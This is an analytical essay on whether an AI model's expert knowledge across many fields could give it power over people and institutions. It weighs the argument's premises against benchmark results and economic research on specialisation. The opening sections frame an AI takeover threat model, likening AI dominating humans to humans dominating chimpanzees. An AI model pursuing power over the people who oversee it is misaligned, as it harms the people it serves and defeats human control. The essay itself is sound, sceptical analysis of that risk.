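# Expert knowledge of every field in one AI system: whether breadth gives power, and what limits it

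## The argument that knowing every field gives a machine power

A human expert usually spends a career on one field. A cardiologist studies for ten years or more before she treats patients alone, and she does not learn contract law and metallurgy to the same standard. Engineers, however, train a single large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on text from nearly every field in which people publish. Some computer scientists, economists and philosophers expect such a model to gain practical power that no organisation of human specialists can match. Others think that much of what makes experts effective is never written down, or stays inside the organisations where they work, and that this sets a low limit on what a model trained on text can do.

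The model is trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text. A program compares each guess with the actual next word, then slightly strengthens or weakens the model's internal connections, which are numbers, so that later guesses improve. Doing this across recipes, court rulings and scientific findings is an effective way to learn the structure behind them, according to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025). When people say that a model "knows" something, they mean roughly that it answers correctly when asked.

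A model can also query a search engine or database before it answers, which gives it material too new or too obscure for its training to have captured. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, explained in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) that older keyword search missed any document that used different words for the same subject, while a language model can find it. This matters across fields because two fields often have different names for the same thing.

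### Chimpanzees and the collective brain

The question of whether breadth gives power comes up in debates about whether AI could one day dominate people as people dominate other animals. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said that less intelligent things generally do not control more intelligent ones, and that the only good exception he could think of was a baby controlling its mother. Humans' control over chimpanzees fits this pattern, and it is natural to attribute it to the intelligence of individual humans.

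Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, thinks individual cleverness gets too much credit for innovation. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that inventions come from people's ability to learn from one another, not from a talented few who hand them down to everyone else. They describe a society or social network as a "collective brain" whose members need not understand why a technique works. People copy what seems to succeed, sometimes change it a little, and others copy the improvement. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, large leaps come mostly from luck and from recombining existing ideas, and rarely from reasoning out the causes.

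If this is right, larger and better-connected populations should build up know-how faster. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports two examples that Henrich cites as evidence. In Polynesia and Oceania, the more populous islands had more sophisticated tools for fishing and marine foraging. In Britain, innovation rose after 1840, when a reform let anyone post a letter for a penny. Both examples fit the prediction, though neither is conclusive alone. The more populous islands may also have had richer resources, and Britain was building railways in the same years.

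Chimpanzees lack most of this accumulation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares human culture to a ratchet, because each generation keeps earlier gains and adds to them, and contrasts it with the relatively stagnant culture of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees can innovate collectively. In one case in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, several animals explored separately and watched one another, which led to a new technique that then spread through the group. But chimpanzees have not built such innovations on one another over thousands of generations.

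If accumulated knowledge spread across many people put humans ahead, then a single AI system that starts with much of the recorded part of that knowledge might overtake them.

The analogy has a serious gap, though, because chimpanzees never had access to what humans knew, while humans supplied the knowledge in a model's training text and still have it. A model's advantage therefore has to come from having all that knowledge together, where one process can draw on it at once. Groups also have knowledge that no single member has, which *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* treats as a subject of its own. An aircraft-engine maker can build an engine that no employee could build alone, and perhaps no set of documents contains the whole of that ability either.

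### Hinton on how much models know

Hinton has made some of the best-known statements about how much more AI knows than a person, but his figure has varied. In May 2023, just after announcing his resignation from Google, he told the BBC that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that spring, "eclipses a person" in general knowledge but reasoned less well, Fortune (2023) reported. Two days later, another Fortune (2023) article quoted him as saying that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human. MIT Sloan's account of one of his talks gave the figure as a thousand times. In June 2025, he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that GPT-4 knows "thousands of times more than you do", according to a transcript by The Singju Post.

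The model had not grown tenfold in the meantime. Hinton offers no method of counting, and the multiples are best read as "very much more". He also said in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) that the largest chatbots of the time had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more than a person does. He infers that a chatbot has a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

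Hinton also qualifies the claim. Business Today (2025) quotes him calling GPT-4 "an expert at everything" but "not a very good expert at everything". He had asked it how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. GPT-4 answered two. The answer is one, since the two sisters are Sally and one other girl. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and that error is now old. But in October 2025 Hinton was still telling the comedian Jon Stewart that a friend who knows a subject well is "probably a bit better" at it than a language model, though the friend would be impressed. His claim is about the range of what models know, and at that date he did not think they had caught up with specialists in their own fields.

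The amount a person knows also does not translate directly into effects. Leverage is the change in real outcomes that a piece of knowledge lets its holder bring about. A person who knows which valve to close during a flood has far more leverage from that one fact than another person has from knowing the date of every medieval council. "Thousands of times more" is at best a measure of the amount of knowledge, not of leverage.

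### The five premises

Two more terms are needed to state the argument exactly. Breadth means expert-level knowledge of many fields in one person or system. An institution is a firm, laboratory, army or state body that joins the work of many specialists. The argument then runs:

1. One model has expert-level knowledge in most fields.
2. People cannot have this, and institutions join specialists only at a cost.
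3. Valuable combinations of existing knowledge remain unmade.
4. Models can find these combinations and use them.
5. The gains turn into power faster than institutions can match.

On a strict reading, Hinton's remarks undercut premise 1, since he puts the models slightly below the specialist. Supporters can instead make the weaker claim that the model is nearly expert in every field. That might be enough, because noticing that a result in one field answers a question in another may take less skill than doing the work of either field, and specialists could check the idea afterwards.

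The standard argument for premise 2 comes from the economist Benjamin Jones. As discoveries pile up, each person can master a smaller share of them, a problem he calls the burden of knowledge. Institutions get around this by employing many people, who then have to explain things to one another. Hinton thinks that explanation is painfully slow. He told Bartlett that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second, while two copies of the same neural network can process different data and then average a trillion connection strengths. This applies to copies that engineers train together, but copies answering different customers do not ordinarily pool what they come across. A simpler and stronger argument for breadth is that a single model can combine chemistry and law without one specialist having to explain their field to another.

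Still, some of the effort that institutions require is useful. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) describe political, legal and scientific institutions as devices that process information and can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". A court or a scientific journal spends much of its effort rejecting bad claims, and a model with all the knowledge in one place would still need some way to do that.

Premise 3 draws on the number of ways knowledge can be combined. In a lecture for the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones described creative work in the arts, science and invention as putting existing ingredients together in new ways, and said the possible combinations are practically infinite. If knowledge is divided into 300 fields, there are 44,850 ways to pick two of them and about 4.5 million ways to pick three, before counting the choice of findings within those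 fields. Nobody has tried them all. But nearly all the untried combinations are worthless. Jones's own example is that a cook's spice rack is no help in building a rocket. Premise 3 therefore needs the word "valuable", and whoever searches needs the judgement to tell which combinations are valuable.

Jones gives a reason for optimism about whether models have that judgement (premise 4). A model that has read all the available text has much more material to combine than any one researcher. Hinton goes further and thinks that training forces a model to find analogies. He once asked GPT-4, when it could not search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy: a hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. He reasons that a model has so much knowledge to fit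 into so few connections that it has to store the general idea of a chain reaction once, and then how the cases differ. This is a good argument that models should hold analogies that people have missed, but the compost heap is weak evidence that they do, because Hinton knew the answer when he asked.

Premise 5, the step from good ideas to power, gets the least support in these interviews. When Bartlett asked how a superintelligent machine might turn on people, Hinton replied that there were so many ways that speculating was not worth it. That may be fair for a machine that is smarter than everyone at everything, but it doesn't establish what breadth alone would achieve.

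The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all five together about a 33% chance. The premises are probably not independent, because a model good enough to make premise 1 true is more likely to make premise 4 true as well, so that person's estimate should be higher. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion could still be true for another reason. A machine might gain power through its speed or the number of its copies, without knowing more than one field.

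### What the records leave out

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a model how to cut her costs. The model combines three facts. Cold slows yeast, so dough that the staff shape in the afternoon can rise overnight in a refrigerator. The law in her country makes night work more expensive than day work. Electricity in her region is cheapest before dawn. The model suggests moving the shaping to the afternoon and running the ovens before dawn. A food chemist, an employment lawyer and an energy adviser would each have supplied one of these facts. All three are recorded knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have written down or otherwise stored in a form that a model can train on or search.

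Whether the plan works depends on things the model has not read. The bakery owner's head baker judges whether dough is ready by pressing it with a finger, and he can't put into words what he feels for. Cold dough feels different, so he will need some weeks to learn it. This is tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that people have not put into words and sometimes cannot. The refrigerator door stopped sealing last week, and the assistant who would do the shaping collects her son from school at three. These facts are local knowledge, which concerns a particular place, time, organisation or person and is known mainly to the people present. A contract in the owner's filing cabinet obliges her to deliver to a café before the new schedule would have any bread ready. The contract is private knowledge, which somebody has written down but keeps from the public.

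Each gap takes something different to fill. The baker's touch takes practice, or instruments and many trial batches. Somebody has to look at the refrigerator and tell the model what they find. The contract already exists as a file, so the model needs only the owner's permission to read it. A local fact can also become a private record, as when someone enters the broken seal in a maintenance log. People readily hand over such records when it suits them. Bartlett told Hinton that an AI agent had ordered drinks to his studio during a recording. The agent found a seller on the web and filled in Bartlett's address and card details, which no training text contained and which he had evidently let it have.

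### Which premise each objection attacks

The objection from tacit knowledge, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, mainly challenges premise 1. If part of an expert's competence was never written down, a model that has read every baking manual still lacks some of what a baker knows. The objection also applies to the second half of premise 4, since using a combination often takes manual skill. Hinton accepts a version of this. He told Bartlett that machines would need a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and recommended plumbing as a career. He also thought Bartlett would, for a while, interview chief executives better than even a model trained on every interviewer anyone could find.

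Local knowledge, which the economist Friedrich Hayek emphasized, is a problem for premises 4 and 5. A combination can be correct in general but useless in a particular building on a particular day, and the people in the building find that out first. Private knowledge counts against premise 1 in any field where the best work is in company files. It also weakens premise 2, because the company that owns the files can combine them with everything public, which an outside model can't do.

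Some objections are not about missing knowledge. Anyone who thinks that researchers have already found the good combinations is denying premise 3. The best-known doubt about premise 4 comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose question Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Dwarkesh's Question* in February 2025. He asked why models that had memorised more or less all human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. A moderately intelligent person with that much in memory, he argued, would surely notice when two findings together implied a cure. The blogger who posted the question had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure. Patel was asking about the models of that time, and one good example would be enough to refute an objection of this form.

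There are two separate objections to premise 5. First, Jones stresses that a promising idea is often the beginning of a research project, and that the remaining tasks may include bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the others become. The second objection concerns who can use the model. If a drug company or a ministry can buy access to the same system, it can combine the model's breadth with its own files, staff and equipment. A defender of premise 5 then has to explain why the model would still have the advantage without those resources.

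## How much a model knows across fields, and how well it uses it

Premise 1 is that one model has expert-level knowledge in most fields. The most direct test is an exam that covers many fields, with questions hard enough to separate specialists from everyone else. By early 2025 the older exams were no longer useful for this, since leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. Two harder exams, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, have largely replaced them.

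### Two exams for specialists

GPQA covers fewer fields but gives a better comparison with people. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, had experts write 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. A high score therefore means the answerer has knowledge or skill that a clever outsider can't get from the web in half an hour.

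Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions with the most reliable answers. OpenAI reported about 80% for o3-mini in January 2025, and Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress with GPQA.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation.

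Contributors could submit a question only after testing it on several leading models and finding that they failed. About 13,000 questions passed this test in more than 70,000 attempts, and reviewers with graduate degrees then improved and selected them in two rounds. Roughly a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer, which another AI model compares with the contributor's answer.

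When the test launched, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, and o3-mini, the best model Phan and colleagues tested, got 13.4% of the text-only questions right. *ReThinker* (2026) gives about 25% for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 45.8% when it could search the web and run code. More capable models have been released in 2026.

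The score nearly tripled in ten months, but models did not end up knowing three times as much, because scores on an exam made of questions that models fail will start near zero whatever the models know. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

### What a broad score leaves open

Hardly anyone could answer both the hummingbird question and the Hebrew one. A specialist who took Humanity's Last Exam would do well on a small part of it and fail the rest, so a model that gets more than a third right across a hundred subjects has done better than any one person could. That supports breadth in the loose sense, but it doesn't show that the model matches the specialist in each subject, because an overall score doesn't show how much results vary between subjects.

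In the launch results, o3-mini correctly answered 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions and 5.2% of those in the humanities. *ReThinker* reports that mathematics makes up about 45% of the text-only questions, which implies that o3-mini scored roughly 9% on the rest. The same calculation gives about 8% for DeepSeek-R1, which scored 8.5% overall, so most of o3-mini's lead over it came from mathematics.

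The scores for single subjects are also unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5% in engineering and o3-mini scored 6.5%, but the published percentages are consistent with a set of only about 62 questions, so the gap is about five questions.

Models have also kept improving quickly at mathematics. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Progress like that would raise a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam even if the model had learned nothing new about Hebrew.

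Experts dispute some of the official answers. Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 200 questions, let the question writers reply, and estimated that experts disagree with the answers to 15.4% of the public set. For biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, and it would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. A disputed answer isn't always wrong, since in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that the others had missed. But if all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect expert would score about 85%.

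The way contributors filtered the questions makes this worse. If a contributor's answer is wrong and a model gives the right one, the model counts as having failed and the question passes the filter. Human reviewers could catch the mistake later, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Experts are also expected to recognize when a question is beyond their knowledge, which the models of early 2025 mostly failed to do. Phan and colleagues asked them to state their confidence in each answer. Every model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by a root-mean-square average of more than 70 percentage points, and it was almost always too high. People outside a field can't easily tell when a confident answer is wrong.

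Given these results, the weaker form of premise 1, that a model is nearly expert in most fields, seems plausible for written questions with definite answers. Testing the strict form requires comparing the model with specialists in each field. GPQA makes this comparison for three sciences, but Phan and colleagues report no score for human experts. They also say that high accuracy on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

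### Stored, recalled, combined and searched

An exam score doesn't distinguish between storing, recalling, combining and searching for facts. A model has *stored* a fact if the fact is in its weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts. It *recalls* the fact when it produces it in response to a particular prompt. It *combines* two facts when it draws a conclusion that needs both, which is hardest when it can't write out the steps. It *searches* when it looks up a fact it hasn't stored, on the web or in a database.

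A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Lukas Berglund and colleagues showed this in 2023 and called the failure they found the reversal curse. GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Across many celebrities, it named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is probably because most text gives the famous name before the obscure one, so training strengthens the connection in that direction. Models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt.

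The reversal curse would be a nuisance in a system that is supposed to join fields. Pharmacologists might nearly always mention a drug before its effect on the blood. A doctor who starts from the blood problem needs the same fact in the opposite order, and a model with the curse might not produce it, even if it had read every paper.

Combining facts is harder. To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder, whom the question doesn't name, and then his mother, Lula Mae Hardaway. Researchers call this a two-hop question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Press and colleagues that models often failed such questions even when they could answer both halves separately. A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each working on what the earlier ones produced. Studies of the models'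 internals found that the earlier layers had often identified the linking fact (here, Stevie Wonder) but the later layers did not use it.

Small models still have this problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with seven short sentences in the prompt. Three give people's birth years, three link people who were born in the same year, and the last is a question about someone's birth year, which the model can find only by following a link. Guessing gives 33%. The best models, with 8 billion connection strengths and a trillion word fragments of training text, got about 50%, and adding some background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These were research models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

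Under good conditions, somewhat larger models can solve two-hop puzzles, which require working out an unstated link before reaching the answer. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), Google's Gemma-2-27B reached high accuracy on such puzzles after seeing 20 solved examples, and its internal activity suggested that it worked out the link first.

The practical remedy is to let the model write out its intermediate steps. Once it has written "the singer is Stevie Wonder", only a one-hop question remains. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) tested a way to get the same benefit with less writing. On one set of two-hop questions, the new method beat other techniques without written steps by more than 20%, but only matched ordinary written reasoning. Commercial models now commonly write out their reasoning before answering, so the old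 two-hop failures matter much less for questions that people actually ask.

They may matter more for connections that nobody has asked about. Written steps help a model that already has a question to work on. But to notice unprompted that a finding in geology bears on a problem in dentistry, a model first has to bring the two together, and written steps can't help it connect them until it has some reason to start. This could partly answer Patel's question about the missing discoveries, though two-hop tests don't settle whether it does.

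Search solves the problem of storage, but a model still has to find the right fact and use it. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put facts about drugs into the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. The model retrieved single facts without error, whether the prompt held 10 facts or 7,000, but its accuracy was only 31.6% on questions that required several facts. Using an outside database in which each fact has its own exact address raised this to 78.9%. Zahn and Chana designed that database, so the size of the improvement needs an independent check. The drop from perfect recall to 31.6% is still striking, because the model had all the facts in its prompt in both cases.

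Zahn and Chana also found a weakness in the kind of search that Hinton praised, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning instead of matching keywords. Two sentences about how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib acts on two different proteins are almost identical by that measure, though the numbers in them differ twentyfold. When they filled a collection with such similar sentences, the top result was correct only 20% of the time.

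### Tests on paid work

Clients pay for finished work, which takes more than correct answers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of such work by occupation. It covers 44 occupations done mostly on a computer, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a human-made result for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price spreadsheet and international standards.

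For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabeled work by a human and a model and said which was better. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top figure was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins and 14% ties). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has since run GDPval tasks on newer models and found that GPT-6 Astra needs 24 rounds of action per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Brand and Burnham note that the company's version uses an AI judge to rank models against one another, so it can't replace the 74% as a comparison with people.

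This is better evidence for premise 1 than any exam, because it compares the model with specialists in each occupation. No human account manager would also do as well as film editors and compliance officers at their jobs. But 74% is an average over all the occupations, and a model could reach it while losing badly in a few of them. The judging is also less reliable than such an exact figure might imply, because two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably guess which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

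The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything relevant into the request, and report that models do worse when they get less context. They left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. Many of the tasks are short. The average is about seven hours of a professional's time, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the public set, so a few long tasks pull the average up. The same paper introduces 83 longer tasks, with a median of four hours, that add 36 occupations, but its results still use the original 220.

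AI models did much worse on a second test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 projects, mostly real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, in areas such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. An AI agent, a model that can operate software over many steps, received the client's brief and files. Three people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. In one failed project, the agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

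By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, which covered only the 218 of 240 projects that evaluators had scored before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

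Some of the rise since launch comes from giving the agents more time and resources. The original agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

### Why the two results are so far apart

In February 2026, models won or tied on 74% of GDPval tasks but succeeded on about 4% of Remote Labor Index projects. The standard of comparison explains little of this gap, because both tests compare the model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

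Brand and Burnham point to two differences between the freelance projects and GDPval's tasks. The freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval, and they mostly call for images, video, sound or 3D models, while GDPval mostly calls for documents and spreadsheets. The July results are evidence against length as the main cause, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did not succeed less often on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models finished some long jobs, such as coding or digital art, in minutes, but could not playtest a game in real time.

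The remaining explanation is the kind of work. Even at launch, agents sometimes matched freelancers at writing reports, editing audio and coding interactive charts. They failed at projects that required operating design software, looking at the result and seeing what was wrong with it. For example, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a picture from it. The model was malformed, and the attractive picture it delivered came from an image generator. The researchers' AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. The researchers suspect that the judge has the same trouble operating the software as the agents it grades.

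Low scores on the Remote Labor Index therefore do not refute premise 1, since an architect who couldn't use drawing software would still know architecture. The scores do weaken the second half of premise 4, that models can use the combinations they find, at least when using one means producing something other than text or code. Neither test includes physical work, for which a laboratory trial with novices is more informative. Neither test compares a model with an institution, because the human standard is normally one professional's finished work, without a firm's other specialists to add to it or correct it.

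## Why people specialise, and how institutions combine what specialists know

Premise 2 is that people cannot have expert-level knowledge of most fields, and that institutions get around this only by combining specialists, which has drawbacks. The first half is an old observation. In his lecture for the San Francisco Fed, Jones quoted Albert Einstein's 1932 remark that knowledge had deepened in every science while the human mind's power to absorb it stayed "strictly limited". Einstein concluded that each investigator had to work on a smaller and smaller section. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), Jones had already built an economic model of this idea and looked for its effects in patent records.

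### Learning longer or learning less

Jones first notes that expertise, unlike other kinds of capital such as machines, can't be handed over all at once, because everyone starts life knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As discoveries pile up, a future inventor can study for longer, which leaves her fewer years to invent in, or study something narrower, which means she needs other people to carry out her ideas.

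The model represents the knowledge behind a type of product as a circle. For aircraft, the circle includes fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. An inventor chooses an arc of the circle to master. Call the share she covers *b*, and the depth of knowledge around the circle *D*. She must learn an amount *b* × *D*, and the cost of her education is that amount raised to some positive power. An inventor who covers a larger share has more knowledge to combine and gets useful ideas more often, but the cost of covering any given share rises with *D*. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge from the entire circle, so the team needs 1/*b* people, rounded up.

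Suppose an inventor covers a quarter of the circle and works in a team of four. If the depth doubles and she learns no more than before, she covers an eighth, and the team needs eight people. If she instead learns 50% more, she covers three-sixteenths, and the team needs six. She is then better educated but narrower, as happens whenever depth grows faster than the amount people learn.

The model also predicts that inventors in deep fields will be more specialised and work in larger teams than inventors in shallow ones, but will not study any longer. Inventors choose which type of product to work on, and they avoid crowded fields because duplicated work earns less. Their choices even out lifetime incomes across fields, and in the model each inventor spends the same proportion of that income on education.

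Jones uses the invention of the microprocessor as an example of teamwork that no single member could have replaced. Ted Hoff had the idea, and Stan Mazor joined him in developing the architecture, the plan of what the chip's parts would do. Neither really knew how to turn the plan into a working chip. The writer Michael Malone, whom Jones quotes, says that probably only one person in the world did, Federico Faggin. The example illustrates why inventors need teams, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a model could replace those teams. If only Faggin knew how to take the next step, he had probably not published it, and a model trained on every text of the time would have been stuck at the same point as Hoff and Mazor.

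### What US patents show

Jones tested the model on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The patents name inventors but don't give their ages, so he had a program look up names and postal codes on a public website of birth dates. It found about 55,000 of the inventors.

The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the series. It rose in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined, and in companies, governments and other settings. He used age at first invention as a proxy for the length of education. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, it rose by 0.66 years a decade. The likelihood that an inventor would switch fields between consecutive patents fell by about 6% a decade. For this measure he counted only people who patented alone, because a narrow specialist in a team can appear to change fields when a colleague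 supplies the new expertise.

The differences between fields fit the model too. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. Yet in 31 of the 36 categories, inventors averaged about 29 years old at their first invention. Jones also measured depth more directly, by counting a patent's ancestors, meaning the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more ancestors had larger teams, and solo inventors who started from such patents switched fields less. Age at first invention hardly varied with the number of ancestors.

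The age data are the weakest, because they cover only 7.5% of US inventors. These inventors are not a random sample, because a patent lists an inventor's postal code only if the inventor has not yet signed over the rights to a company or other owner. The figures for team size don't depend on this sample, but they have other possible explanations. Cheaper travel and telephone calls could have made teams larger, or companies could have become more willing to list people as inventors. Jones accepts that each trend could have another cause, but his argument relies on the trends in combination. If people had studied longer while the frontier of knowledge stayed where it was, they should have become broader, but they became narrower.

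Jones also uses the burden of knowledge to explain a puzzle about economic growth. The number of people doing research rose dramatically in the twentieth century, but productivity did not grow any faster. This could be because each researcher can do less, as the burden of knowledge implies, or because researchers found the easy ideas first and have only hard ones left. Both explanations have the same effect on growth in Jones's equations, so growth figures can't distinguish between them. The difference matters for breadth because a system that knew every field would escape the burden of knowledge, but if the easy ideas are gone, it would face the same hard ones as everyone else.

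Jones mentions that the burden might ease for people if a scientific revolution simplified a field, leaving newcomers less to learn, or if schools and universities got better at passing knowledge on. A trained language model avoids the burden, since its owner can copy what it has learned as a file. This supports the first half of premise 2 as a claim about people, but not about machines.

### The penalty for changing fields

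The patent data end in 1999. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Jones co-wrote and *Nature* published, follows researchers into the 2010s and examines how well they do when they move away from their earlier work. The study scores each new paper from 0 to 1 for its distance from the author's previous papers, based on the journals it cites. A paper near 0 draws on much the same material as those previous papers. A paper at 1 is in an area completely new to the author, though it may be familiar to other scientists.

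The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely they were to produce a paper with a large impact. In his lecture, Jones showed that impact fell with distance in the 1970s, more steeply in the 1990s, and most steeply in the 2010s. Patents showed the same result. Hill and colleagues report that the penalty also appears across fields, career stages and funding arrangements, and among researchers who turned to new questions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

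The burden of knowledge would explain why the penalty has grown, because a newcomer today has more to catch up on than one in 1975. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), from The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, praises the data behind an earlier version of the study but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and suggests that the study did not look closely enough at the benefits of changing direction. For example, a biologist who moves into physics might publish a mediocre first paper and then, ten years later, an important one that she could not have written without the move.

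Whether an AI model would avoid the penalty depends on what causes it. If researchers do worse in new fields because they don't know enough, a model that knows both fields should avoid it. But if they do worse because established scientists pay little attention to outsiders, those scientists could also overlook a good idea from a model.

Institutions can avoid the penalty in a way that individuals can't. A chemist who needs legal advice can hire a lawyer instead of becoming one. The time and money needed to get them to work together then become the main concern.

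### What it costs to join specialists

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people specialise. A village can't support a surgeon who operates only on hands, but a large city can. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992), Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit in modern economies. In their model, each member of a larger team does fewer tasks and does them better, but the team is harder to coordinate. The best team size is the one at which adding another member would raise the coordination cost per member by as much as the gain from specialising.

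As an example with invented numbers, suppose each person in a team of *n* produces 10 × √*n* units of output, and coordination uses up *n* units per person. In a team of 10, each person produces about 21.6 units after coordination. In a team of 25 the figure is 25, and in a team of 50 it falls to about 20.7. The best size is 25, even if thousands of people are available. If better management halves the output lost to coordination, the best size rises to 100.

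More knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile in this model. If the 10 in the formula becomes 12, the best team size rises from 25 to 36. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialisation has grown with knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors when Becker and Murphy wrote. But they note that American doctors were much more specialised than doctors in Canada and Western Europe. Doctors there presumably had access to the same medical knowledge, so the way a country organises medicine seems to matter as well.

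Coordination costs have several sources. People have more reason to slack off when they receive a smaller share of what the team produces. When every specialist is essential, each can threaten to hold up the work unless the others pay more. With more specialists, there are also more chances for someone to misunderstand a message or send a misleading one. These problems are worse where people don't trust one another or courts don't enforce contracts. A team can span several companies. A firm that makes car doors for General Motors is part of the team that builds the car, and contracts take the place of the instructions a manager would give inside one firm.

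Becker and Murphy's examples show why people sometimes choose to stay broad. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. Parents usually don't know what is wrong with their child, so if paediatricians specialised, they would have to see several to find out. Specialists do treat liver disease and cancer in children, because detecting and treating these illnesses takes so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it.

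Some people train in two fields to avoid the difficulty of working with someone from the other. Becker and Murphy observe that a growing number take advanced degrees in both law and economics, while fewer combine medicine with economics, which they attribute to the greater cost of a medical degree. This is evidence for premise 2, because it shows that people will pay to become expert in two fields when the price is low enough. Adding medicine to a model that already knows economics costs much less than a second degree, at least for the part of medicine that is in texts.

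### Why most people in an organisation never talk

The time people spend talking to each other is the easiest part of coordination to count. In a team of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs when each pair is counted once. Ten people make 45 pairs, and fifty people make 1,225. If every pair had to talk for 15 minutes a week, each person would spend two and a quarter hours a week in these conversations in the team of ten, and more than twelve hours in the team of fifty.

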